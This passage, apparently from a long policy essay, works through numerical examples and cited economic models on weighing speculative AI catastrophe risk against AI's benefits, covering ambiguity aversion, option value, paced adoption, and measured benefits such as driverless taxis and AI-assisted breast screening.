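The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people pay for protection. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* considers people who, like the agency, pay before they find out whether the loss will happen. It derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion makes them spend more on both insurance and self-protection.

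### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that people who defend the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information.

Suppose a player must bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", and somebody offers to reveal beforehand whether the ball is yellow:

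1. Without the information, the player bets on "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance of winning and is worth $67.
2. With the information, a yellow ball wins either way. If the ball isn't yellow, the player has to choose between red and black.
3. At that point the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-prior rule picks red.
4. The player can foresee this. Accepting the information therefore amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which is worth only $33 in the worst case.

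So the player turns the information down, and would even pay up to $33 to avoid hearing it.

Always sticking to the original plan avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the player can first pay for the right to win $100 if the ball is yellow. The best plan is to bet on black as well after buying that right, and to bet on red otherwise. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the right is worthless, and a player who bought it faces the same choice as one who didn't. Yet the player who bought it bets on black and the other bets on red, only because one of them spent money earlier.

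Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the player who refuses the information isn't afraid of knowledge. The player expects to change plans after hearing it and would prefer to be unable to. If the player could commit to "black or yellow" in advance, the information would do no harm. Siniscalchi says that a theory can have any two of these features in full, but not all three:

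- It allows every kind of attitude to ambiguity.
- It judges each later choice only by what can still happen.
- It has people carry out their original plans.

Expected-value theory keeps the last two and gives up the first. Siniscalchi sees no rule of rationality that obliges everyone to make that trade.

The reply shows that the player's behaviour is coherent, but it is not very reassuring for an agency. A government can commit itself to a plan, for example by signing a 25-year contract, but this commitment would also stop it from dropping a remedy that fails. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) takes a middle position, preferring theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to.

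Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why the common choices feel right. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so avoiding such bets is a good habit. People then apply the habit to an urn that nobody has rigged. The habit may suit Programme B's assumed effect, which could be exaggerated, but an agency that suspects exaggeration can lower its estimate without any special attitude to ambiguity.

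### May a public body act on it?

A donor may dislike unknown odds as a matter of taste, but an agency has to justify its choices to the people whose lives depend on them. Its best justification for avoiding unknown odds would be that those people dislike them too.

*The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) examines how much more ambiguity-averse people would pay for safety. Ambiguity aversion makes them act as if their risk of death were higher. People at higher risk of death have less use for money, so they will give up more of it for a given reduction in risk, provided that an extra dollar is worth more to them alive than dead. But the paper's numerical example suggests that this effect can't justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to put on ambiguous risks.

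A rough calculation for Programme B is consistent with this. In the simplest case, where money has no value to people after they die, the amount they would pay to reduce their risk of death is inversely proportional to their chance of survival. B's catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, so a probability of 1 to 5 percent means a personal risk of 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Raising that risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percent increases the value of a life by about 0.4 percent, from $10 million to $10.04 million. That would make B's 800 deaths equivalent to 803.

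Even this small premium isn't guaranteed. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey show in *The value of a statistical life under changes in ambiguity* that ambiguity aversion alone isn't enough to raise the value of a life when people perceive more ambiguity.

A more serious problem for a public body is that the worst-prior rule, like minimax regret, lets one forecaster decide the result. Suppose 99 credible experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and one puts it at 5 percent. If B works as assumed and the agency counts total deaths, the rule requires it to fund B. The average forecast is 0.149 percent, and at that chance B prevents only 119 deaths in expectation. The smooth model is easier to defend in public because it gives the lone expert extra influence without letting that expert decide the result.

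The agency also has to decide which possibilities to consider. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* points out that models with several probabilities still assume a fixed list of possible states of the world, and that abstract theory doesn't say how to draw it up. Suppose somebody adds the possibility that B backfires, raising the probability of catastrophe by one ten-thousandth of its value. B's worst case becomes 40,009,000 deaths, 5,000 more than A's. Under the worst-prior rule, the agency would then reject B, even if hardly anyone thought a backfire was likely.

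## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

The agency could spend a year or two gathering more evidence before it chooses between the programmes. Whether that makes sense depends on how likely the new evidence is to change its choice and on what the agency loses by waiting.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing:

value of information = average result if the agency learns first − best average result if it doesn't

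Suppose the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. If the agency funds Programme B now, it prevents 2,400 deaths in expectation. If it could learn the true probability first, it would fund Programme A at 1 percent and B at 5 percent.

Now suppose the probability is 3 percent, but B's effect is equally likely to be zero or double the assumed figure. B again prevents 2,400 deaths in expectation. An agency that could learn the true effect before choosing would fund A if B does nothing.

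| What the agency learns first | Bad news for B | Good news for B | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 2,400 | |
| Probability of catastrophe | 1,000 (funds A) | 4,000 (funds B) | 2,500 | 100 |
| B's effect | 1,000 (funds A) | 4,800 (funds B) | 2,900 | 500 |

Studying the remedy is therefore worth five times as much as refining the forecast. At 1 percent, B is only slightly worse than A, so choosing it by mistake loses 200 lives, compared with 1,000 if B does nothing.

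If the agency is unsure of both B's effect and the probability of catastrophe, it still needs to learn only the effect. A doubly effective B prevents 1,600 deaths even if the probability is 1 percent, so it beats A under either forecast, while a useless B never beats A. Once the agency knows B's effect, learning the probability wouldn't change its choice, so it has no reason to pay for that information.

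This depends on the ranges. If the two possible forecasts were 0.1 and 5.9 percent, which also average 3 percent, learning which was right would be worth 460 deaths, nearly as much as learning B's effect.

Real studies can also give wrong results, which can remove most of their value. Suppose a study of B gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. After a bad result, B would still have a 20 percent chance of working and would prevent 960 deaths in expectation, slightly fewer than A. The study would then prevent only 20 additional deaths in expectation. If it were right 75 percent of the time, it would prevent none, because the agency would fund B whatever the result.

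Waiting for a perfect forecast is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 4 percent of the programmes' value (100 out of 2,500). For a perfect answer about B's effect, the limit is about 17 percent (500 out of 2,900). If the benefits arrive evenly over 25 years, each year of delay loses 4 percent. The agency could therefore wait up to one year for the forecast, though nobody is likely to settle the probability of an AI catastrophe in that time. It could wait just over four years for the answer about B.

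### What the agency can undo

The agency can fund B while it gathers evidence about it. Suppose a perfect test of B takes a year. If the agency funds nothing during that year and then chooses, it prevents 2,784 deaths in expectation. If it funds B during the test and then keeps or drops it, it prevents 2,880. Waiting is better than starting only if the agency can't drop B once it starts, for example because B requires a 25-year contract. In that case, the agency should wait, because signing now would prevent only 2,400 deaths in expectation, compared with 2,784 if it waits.

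Economists have studied this effect of irreversible choices since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to develop wilderness whose value might become clearer later. Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million, and the valley it would flood is worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal odds. The valley's average value is $90 million, so a planner who ignored the chance of learning more would build. But if the true value will be clear next year, the planner can wait and build only if the valley turns out to be worth $20 million. The average result is then $130 million, minus the cost of a year's delay.

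The extra $30 million is the valley's *option value*, or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying a decision. It would be zero if engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, because the planner could then build the dam now and remove it if later evidence counted against it.

People who want to slow AI down often make an argument of this form, but people who want to slow down regulation can use it too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two opposing irreversibilities that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. If a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke and the pollution turns out to be harmless, the money spent is lost, so there is a reason to wait. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for many years after emissions fall, which is a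 reason to act early.

When a policy's cost can't be recovered, uncertainty can greatly raise the level of harm needed to justify it. In Pindyck's simplest model, a regulator can end emissions permanently by paying a cost it will never recover, while the harm from pollution changes unpredictably. Instead of acting at the level of harm that would justify the policy under ordinary analysis, the regulator should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ depends on the discount rate and on how the harm changes over time. With a 4 percent discount rate, no trend and typical yearly swings of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as high. This result assumes that none of the cost can be recovered. Pindyck also cites Charles Kolstad's result that if all of it can be recovered and pollution is permanent, society should pollute less today the faster it is learning.

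For AI, then, it matters which step is harder to reverse. A developer that lets anyone download a model can't recall the copies, so holding the model back has option value. Delaying a law also has option value if the law would make developers rebuild their data centres, which could waste billions. Lawmakers can repeal a reporting rule fairly cheaply, which strengthens the case for the process rules that both Casper and colleagues and Bommasani's group support.

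### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Option value favours delay only if people learn something while they wait. Two economic models of AI reach different conclusions mainly because they differ in their assumptions about how that learning happens.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that come to light in a disaster, and some of the industries using it by then will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether the disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. An industry should adopt the new technology when:

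this year's gain > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss from being stuck with it

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The paper's example starts with μ at 20 percent and sets λ at 5 percent and η at 50 percent. If the industry adopts immediately, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that a disaster arrives in the first year and the industry can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

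The least dangerous industries should therefore adopt the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the model assumes that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. With faster growth, more of the benefit also comes in the distant future, so a short delay now matters less.

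Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

They advise readers to treat the conclusions with caution, and the 60-year figure deserves particular caution. The example discounts the future at 4 percent a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8 percent a year is worth 500 times the first year's loss, compared with about 71 times if it grows by 2.6 percent. A small change in either rate would therefore change the answer greatly. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting. If it were 50 percent more productive from the start, the same formula would give full adoption after about 29 years in the slower-growth case.

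In this model, society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which only real use reveals harm. In Gans's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

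Suppose first that people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful (larger than b), and δ the weight on the second period. Full adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below:

(1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)

The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the steps of its proof lead to a plus. If the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and δ is 0.9, the limit is 49 percent, compared with 33 percent without any learning. A government that thinks AI will probably do more harm than good on average might therefore still allow it, in order to find out.

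If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from using AI makes optimists adopt less at first and pessimists adopt more. With the same numbers, an optimist who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent would adopt AI across the whole economy if there were nothing to learn, and a pessimist who puts it at 35 percent would not adopt it at all. If use produces evidence, the optimist should start with about 59 percent of the economy and the pessimist with about 46 percent.

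Gans's assumption fits many documented harms. Researchers could hardly learn in a laboratory how chatbots affect millions of lonely teenagers, or how employers change their hiring once everyone has the same software. The assumption fits catastrophe much less well, because the evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Gans mostly considers harms like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which a government could still change course.

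Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, an AI company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure, and nobody can reverse the technology's spread. A regulator who wants to do well in the worst case does best to cap how far the company can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The company will sometimes expand more slowly than the cap allows. Because it is keener to expand than society is, this is a sign that it has learned something worrying, and society gains from the slower pace.

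A speed limit of this kind is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But the regulator has to set the limit at the point where it would stop if it were running the technology itself, so it still needs its own estimate of the danger, and the limit could be very loose.

### Pacing AI when safety research may not work

Waiting can also give people time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how much time a government would need if nobody knows how productive safety research is.

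In this model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. The government aims to limit the chance of catastrophe in any month. It also aims to keep development from falling more than 12 months behind schedule, so that a rival country can't take the lead. Catastrophe here means humans permanently losing control over AI, which need not involve mass death.

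The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the monthly limit if nobody did any safety research. The calculation then goes as follows:

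1. Cutting the danger by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
2. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months.
3. The government can allow at most 18 + 12 = 30 months.
4. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, even 30 months is too short, and no policy can keep both promises.

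Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The company does only safety research for the first year, then develops AI at the original pace. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Even at 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent.

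Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce customers' losses. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, it could shorten the first phase to 7.5 months, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent. As in the running example, a lot depends on how well the remedy works. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the chance of catastrophe, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model. In that case, one policy that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the chance by about five percentage points.

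The monthly limit of about 4.8 percent still allows a high total risk. A company that stayed right at the limit for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy does well because it keeps the risk far below the limit for most of that time. It also requires someone to measure the monthly probability of losing control of AI, which nobody can do if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about such probabilities.

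### When late action costs more

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. These risks are roughly Pindyck's two irreversibilities, and identifying them doesn't show which is larger.

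Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that waiting often does more damage when AI systems connect to each other and to things like power grids. Failures in such networks can spread like a disease, so the damage from delay multiplies, while the downsides of acting early usually just add up. Closing a border, for example, works best before an epidemic arrives, when officials know least about it.

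Suppose preliminary tests suggest a 30 percent chance that a flaw is spreading through software in 100 hospitals, and the final results will take four weeks. Suspending the software until then would do as much harm as letting the flaw reach 300 more hospitals. If the number of affected hospitals would double every week, officials should suspend the software now, because a real flaw would reach 1,500 more hospitals before the results arrive, or 450 in expectation. They should wait if the flaw would reach only 100 more hospitals each week, since the expected number is then 120.

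Kolt and colleagues would let regulators tighten safety standards based on interim test results. This is good advice for harms that spread quickly, but many don't. A biased hiring tool does damage every week, but the weekly damage doesn't keep doubling. The costs of early action can also compound. If a rule lowered economic growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, the economy would be about 14 percent smaller after 25 years than without the rule.

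A government can prepare without restricting anything. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before the dangers are unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Hiring inspectors and learning to test models costs money, but it lets a government respond faster later, which makes it an option in Arrow and Fisher's sense.

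If-then commitments, which require an agreed response once a particular finding is made, can also save time. The trigger has to come early enough for the response to take effect. If new safeguards take a year to build, a trigger six months before the danger is too late. The trigger also has to measure the right thing. Kolt and colleagues prefer to leave regulators some discretion because nobody can list every danger in advance. A government could combine a fixed trigger with discretion by choosing a finding that always requires action and letting regulators act sooner if something else alarms them.

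### Whether a warning would come in time

Some people expect a smaller disaster to settle the argument before a catastrophe happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave such an event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) a 62 percent chance by 2050, and even odds of coming by 2035 if it happened in that period. Together these figures imply about a 31 percent chance of a warning by 2035, another 31 percent between then and 2050, and a 38 percent chance of none by 2050.

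That may be too late. In the panel's forecasts for rapid AI progress, a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 comes before the end of 2030. The two sets of forecasts aren't fully comparable, because the one for smaller disasters doesn't assume rapid progress, which would probably make warnings come earlier too.

A warning also has to be informative. The panel thought the most likely smaller disasters were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. If a faulty AI system shut down a power grid and 50 people died, governments would learn a lot about power grids but little about whether AI could help someone start a pandemic. Even forecasters who think catastrophe very unlikely may expect an accident like that, so it shouldn't change their minds much.

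Governments would then have to respond. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25 percent chance by 2028. Governments can move faster than these forecasts suggest. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, although this didn't count toward the forecast because the models had already been released.

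In Gan's scenario, a government that waited for clear danger would have very little time to act. At full speed, the monthly risk stays below the limit for the first 13 of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the total risk comes in the last three. A pause that began after about month 16 would add more risk than it removed if the company kept its usual share of computing power on safety research during the pause and then carried on as before.

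The running example shows how early a warning would have to come. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent. Suppose also that a smaller disaster will occur after exactly ten years if the probability is 5 percent, but never if it is 1 percent. No real warning would be this informative. The programmes' benefits again arrive evenly over 25 years.

| Plan | Deaths prevented at 1 percent | Deaths prevented at 5 percent | Average |
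|---|---|---|---|
| Fund B throughout | 800 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Fund A, and switch to B after a warning | 1,000 | 2,800 | 1,900 |
| Fund B, and switch to A if ten years pass without a warning | 920 | 4,000 | 2,460 |

Starting with A and waiting for a warning is the worst of the three plans. It would beat funding B throughout only if the warning came within about 20 months. The agency does best by starting with B and stopping if ten years pass without a warning.

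## Counting what precaution gives up

Precautions can lead to deaths as well as financial costs. A rule against one danger may create another, or hold back a technology that would have saved people. So far the running example has included only one such loss, the 1,000 lives that Programme A would have saved with the same budget.

If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, Programme B prevents 2,400 deaths in expectation, 1,400 more than A. B stays ahead only if its side effects cause fewer than 1,400 deaths, or 56 a year for 25 years. B would lose its entire advantage if its safety tests caused a two-year delay to a medical tool that would have saved 700 people a year.

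### Four kinds of risk trade-off

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener sorted the dangers that precautions create. They asked whether the new danger is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of danger | **Risk offset:** a city bans driverless taxis, and human drivers injure its residents instead | **Risk transfer:** a country forbids tests of AI hacking agents, so developers run them abroad, and the agents break into foreign hospitals |
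| Different danger | **Risk substitution:** Italy suspends ChatGPT to protect users' personal data, and the same users lose a tool they need for work | **Risk transformation:** a pause in civilian AI exempts the armed forces, so researchers move to weapons that threaten people in other countries |

The two examples on the right adapt worries from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could backfire. For instance, hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. A pause that comes too early might also make people unwilling to accept a later one that they need.

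Some of these side effects would make the catastrophe itself more likely, as would a ban whose enforcement could start a nuclear war. If such effects cancelled even 60 percent of B's reduction in the chance of catastrophe, A would be the better programme. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, and he notes that calls for a pause could also do good, for example by bringing in money for safety research. The list is useful for checking a proposal, but it can't show that pauses do more harm than good overall.

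Remedies for documented harms have side effects too, and driverless taxis are the best-measured case.

### Benefits that people have measured

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the distance its cars covered, which incident databases don't record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,024 estimated for human drivers. They also had 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a 95 percent reduction. If these figures are right, banning the cars would have prevented about 183 injury crashes but led to about 1,024 others.

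The human figure comes from police records for the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

A bigger doubt is whether "all human drivers" is the right comparison. That group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, whereas someone who can't get a driverless taxi may take an ordinary one with a sober driver. Waymo says no public data are good enough for a comparison with taxis.

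Waymo is also judging its own cars, but Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. They read the description of each crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, very close to Waymo's own result. The overall reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

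Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a good comparison of deaths alone, because American traffic kills only a little more than one person per 100 million miles. The results also don't show how safe other companies' cars are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that these comparisons need an operator's mileage, so they cover only operators that publish it. A company with a poor safety record has less reason to publish its mileage.

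The evidence from breast screening is better in one respect, because researchers could run a randomised trial. MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read those with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

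With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and they did 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

Finding more cancers doesn't always save lives, since some would never have made the patient ill. A better measure is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, because those are often cancers that the screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. So AI greatly reduced the radiologists' work without making screening worse, and may well have improved it, but nobody has yet shown that fewer women die.

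Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is the nearest thing to an experiment in taking away a general-purpose AI system. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority acted against OpenAI over privacy, and Italians lost access to the chatbot for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with others in Europe.

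Their first paper, which covered more than 8,000 programmers, found that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered as people worked around the block. That is equivalent to losing one working day in a month. A later version, with more than 36,000 programmers, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

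The suspension may therefore have had little overall effect on programmers, and it is unclear whether that effect was harmful or beneficial. A similar block today would probably harm them far more, because AI systems have become much better at writing code since 2023.

These benefits get grades by the same standard as the widespread harms:

| Benefit | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that AI causes it | Largest gap |
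|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injuries with Waymo's cars | Strong | Moderate to strong | How riders would otherwise have travelled |
| Better or cheaper breast screening | Strong | Strong | Deaths prevented |
| More output from programmers with ChatGPT in 2023 | Mixed | Weak | Effects lasting more than a few days |

### What a rule on frontier models would delay

The two benefits with the best evidence come from specialised systems. Many proposals to prevent catastrophe apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. For example, the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4 and would not have stopped driverless taxis or AI that reads mammograms. Opponents of such a rule therefore can't count Waymo's 841 avoided injury crashes among the benefits it would give up. They would have a stronger argument against a tax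 on data centres or a limit on chips, which could also slow specialised systems.

A rule on frontier models mostly delays the next model, and people keep the one they have. Suppose a hospital's current AI assistant saves each nurse five hours of paperwork a week, and its successor would save six. In a three-month delay, each nurse would lose one hour a week, or 13 hours in total. Counting all six hours that the successor saves each week would overstate the loss as 78 hours.

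In medicine, the loss from delay depends on what is holding treatments back. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, briefly delaying a model that proposes new ones may not delay any treatments. Bostrom, who wants AI to advance quickly, also doubts that systems just short of human level would soon cut death rates much, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

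The delay could still mean losing large benefits if the next model were much more powerful than the current one. The lost benefits grow with the model's power, but a more powerful model may also be more dangerous.

### Longer lives

The largest benefits people hope for have not happened yet. Bostrom considers what a superintelligence could do for health, including ending ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building a superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

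People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the average would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success extended remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

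The 97 percent figure applies if a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3 percent a year, the limit falls to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

The formula also assumes that people must launch now or never. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he usually recommends a short delay. Suppose launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2 percent of everyone, would have survived a launch, which roughly cancels the gain. The best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years.

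The 2.5 percent seems much too high for this purpose. It comes from assuming that someone with 40 years left is as likely to die next year as in any later year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. With realistic death rates, the same method would give a wait of roughly eight to ten years in the first case instead of eight months.

### Greater wealth

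Charles Jones, who later argued for much more spending on AI safety, asked a similar question about economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone, how large a chance should people accept?

How much risk is worth taking for greater wealth depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption is worth the same however rich they already are. If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of an average American's life only about a sixth more valuable than it is now, so there is little reason to risk catastrophe for it.

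| γ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

The limits rise in the last column because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumer goods do. Someone who is likely to die of cancer can reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI in return for a cure.

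If γ is 3 and AI brings no health gains, the 3 percent chance of near-extinction that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament is above Jones's limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below it. If AI halves death rates, both forecasts are far below the limit. The comparison favors AI because the forecasts allow for such powerful systems never arriving, while Jones's limits apply to a decision to use them.

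Growiec and Prettner are more cautious. A planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion might give up AI that could do all human work if nobody could eliminate the risk of extinction.

### Whose lives count, and who decides

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores future generations, what people actually want, and consent.

The first objection can reverse the result. Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The delay saves eight million of the eight billion people alive today in expectation, but a superintelligence might have saved up to 62 million people who die during that year. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future people from living, the delay saves another 100 million lives in expectation and is clearly worthwhile.

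Bostrom accepts that future generations matter but says he has set them aside. In 2003 he argued that they could justify very long delays. Replying online to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he wouldn't endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. One reader answered that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a remote chance of immortality. Another thought that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and friends.

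Jones also argues that if AI permanently doubled everyone's lifespan, future people would benefit too, so caring about them could *raise* the acceptable risk, to as much as 50 percent in a simple case. But this again assumes that the choice is now or never. If people could make AI safer first, later generations would still get longer lives.

Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to risk human extinction for a thousand-year life. He may be right, though he offers no survey. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence. Jones gives a reason to take this requirement seriously in an article from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, where he writes that the entrepreneurs taking the gamble by designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But a long halt would also put some people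 at risk without their consent, including patients who might otherwise have lived to see a cure.

### The same standard for speculative benefits

Nobody has observed either an AI catastrophe or an AI that cures ageing, so someone who discounts the catastrophe because the evidence is weak must discount the cure for the same reason.

The two also depend on some of the same assumptions. If superintelligence never arrives, it will neither kill everyone nor let anyone live for 1,400 years. A critic who dismisses the danger because such systems are science fiction can't consistently oppose regulation for delaying their medical benefits. A campaigner who expects AI to become powerful enough to wipe out humanity should accept that it might also become powerful enough to cure many diseases.

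Doubt about whether superintelligence will arrive therefore affects both sides of Bostrom's comparison equally and leaves the 97 percent limit unchanged. What can change it is doubt about whether a superintelligence that spares humanity would also deliver such long lives. Suppose that success otherwise leaves people with the 40 years they already had:

| Chance that success brings 1,400 years of life | Average remaining life after success | Highest acceptable risk |
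|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1,400 years | 97 percent |
| 10 percent | 176 years | 77 percent |
| 1 percent | 54 years | 25 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 41 years | 3 percent |

Nobody has a better basis for choosing a row in this table than for choosing a forecast of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such forecasts are feelings dressed up as numbers applies equally to estimates of the benefits.

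Even if the evidence on both sides is equally weak, the permanence of extinction is a reason to give the catastrophe more weight. A cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone born afterwards, though it comes too late for the people who die during the delay.

The speculative benefits of AI can easily outweigh the difference between A and B. If AI were certain to end all death, a 12-minute delay would cancel B's lead of 1,400 lives. If the chance were one in a thousand, the delay would have to be about eight days. An agency that ignores the catastrophe as too speculative should also ignore the lives AI might save, and would then fund A. An agency that counts both has to estimate how long B would delay AI, if at all. A programme that pays for better locks on AI laboratories might cause no delay, while one that makes every developer wait for a licence could delay AI by months.
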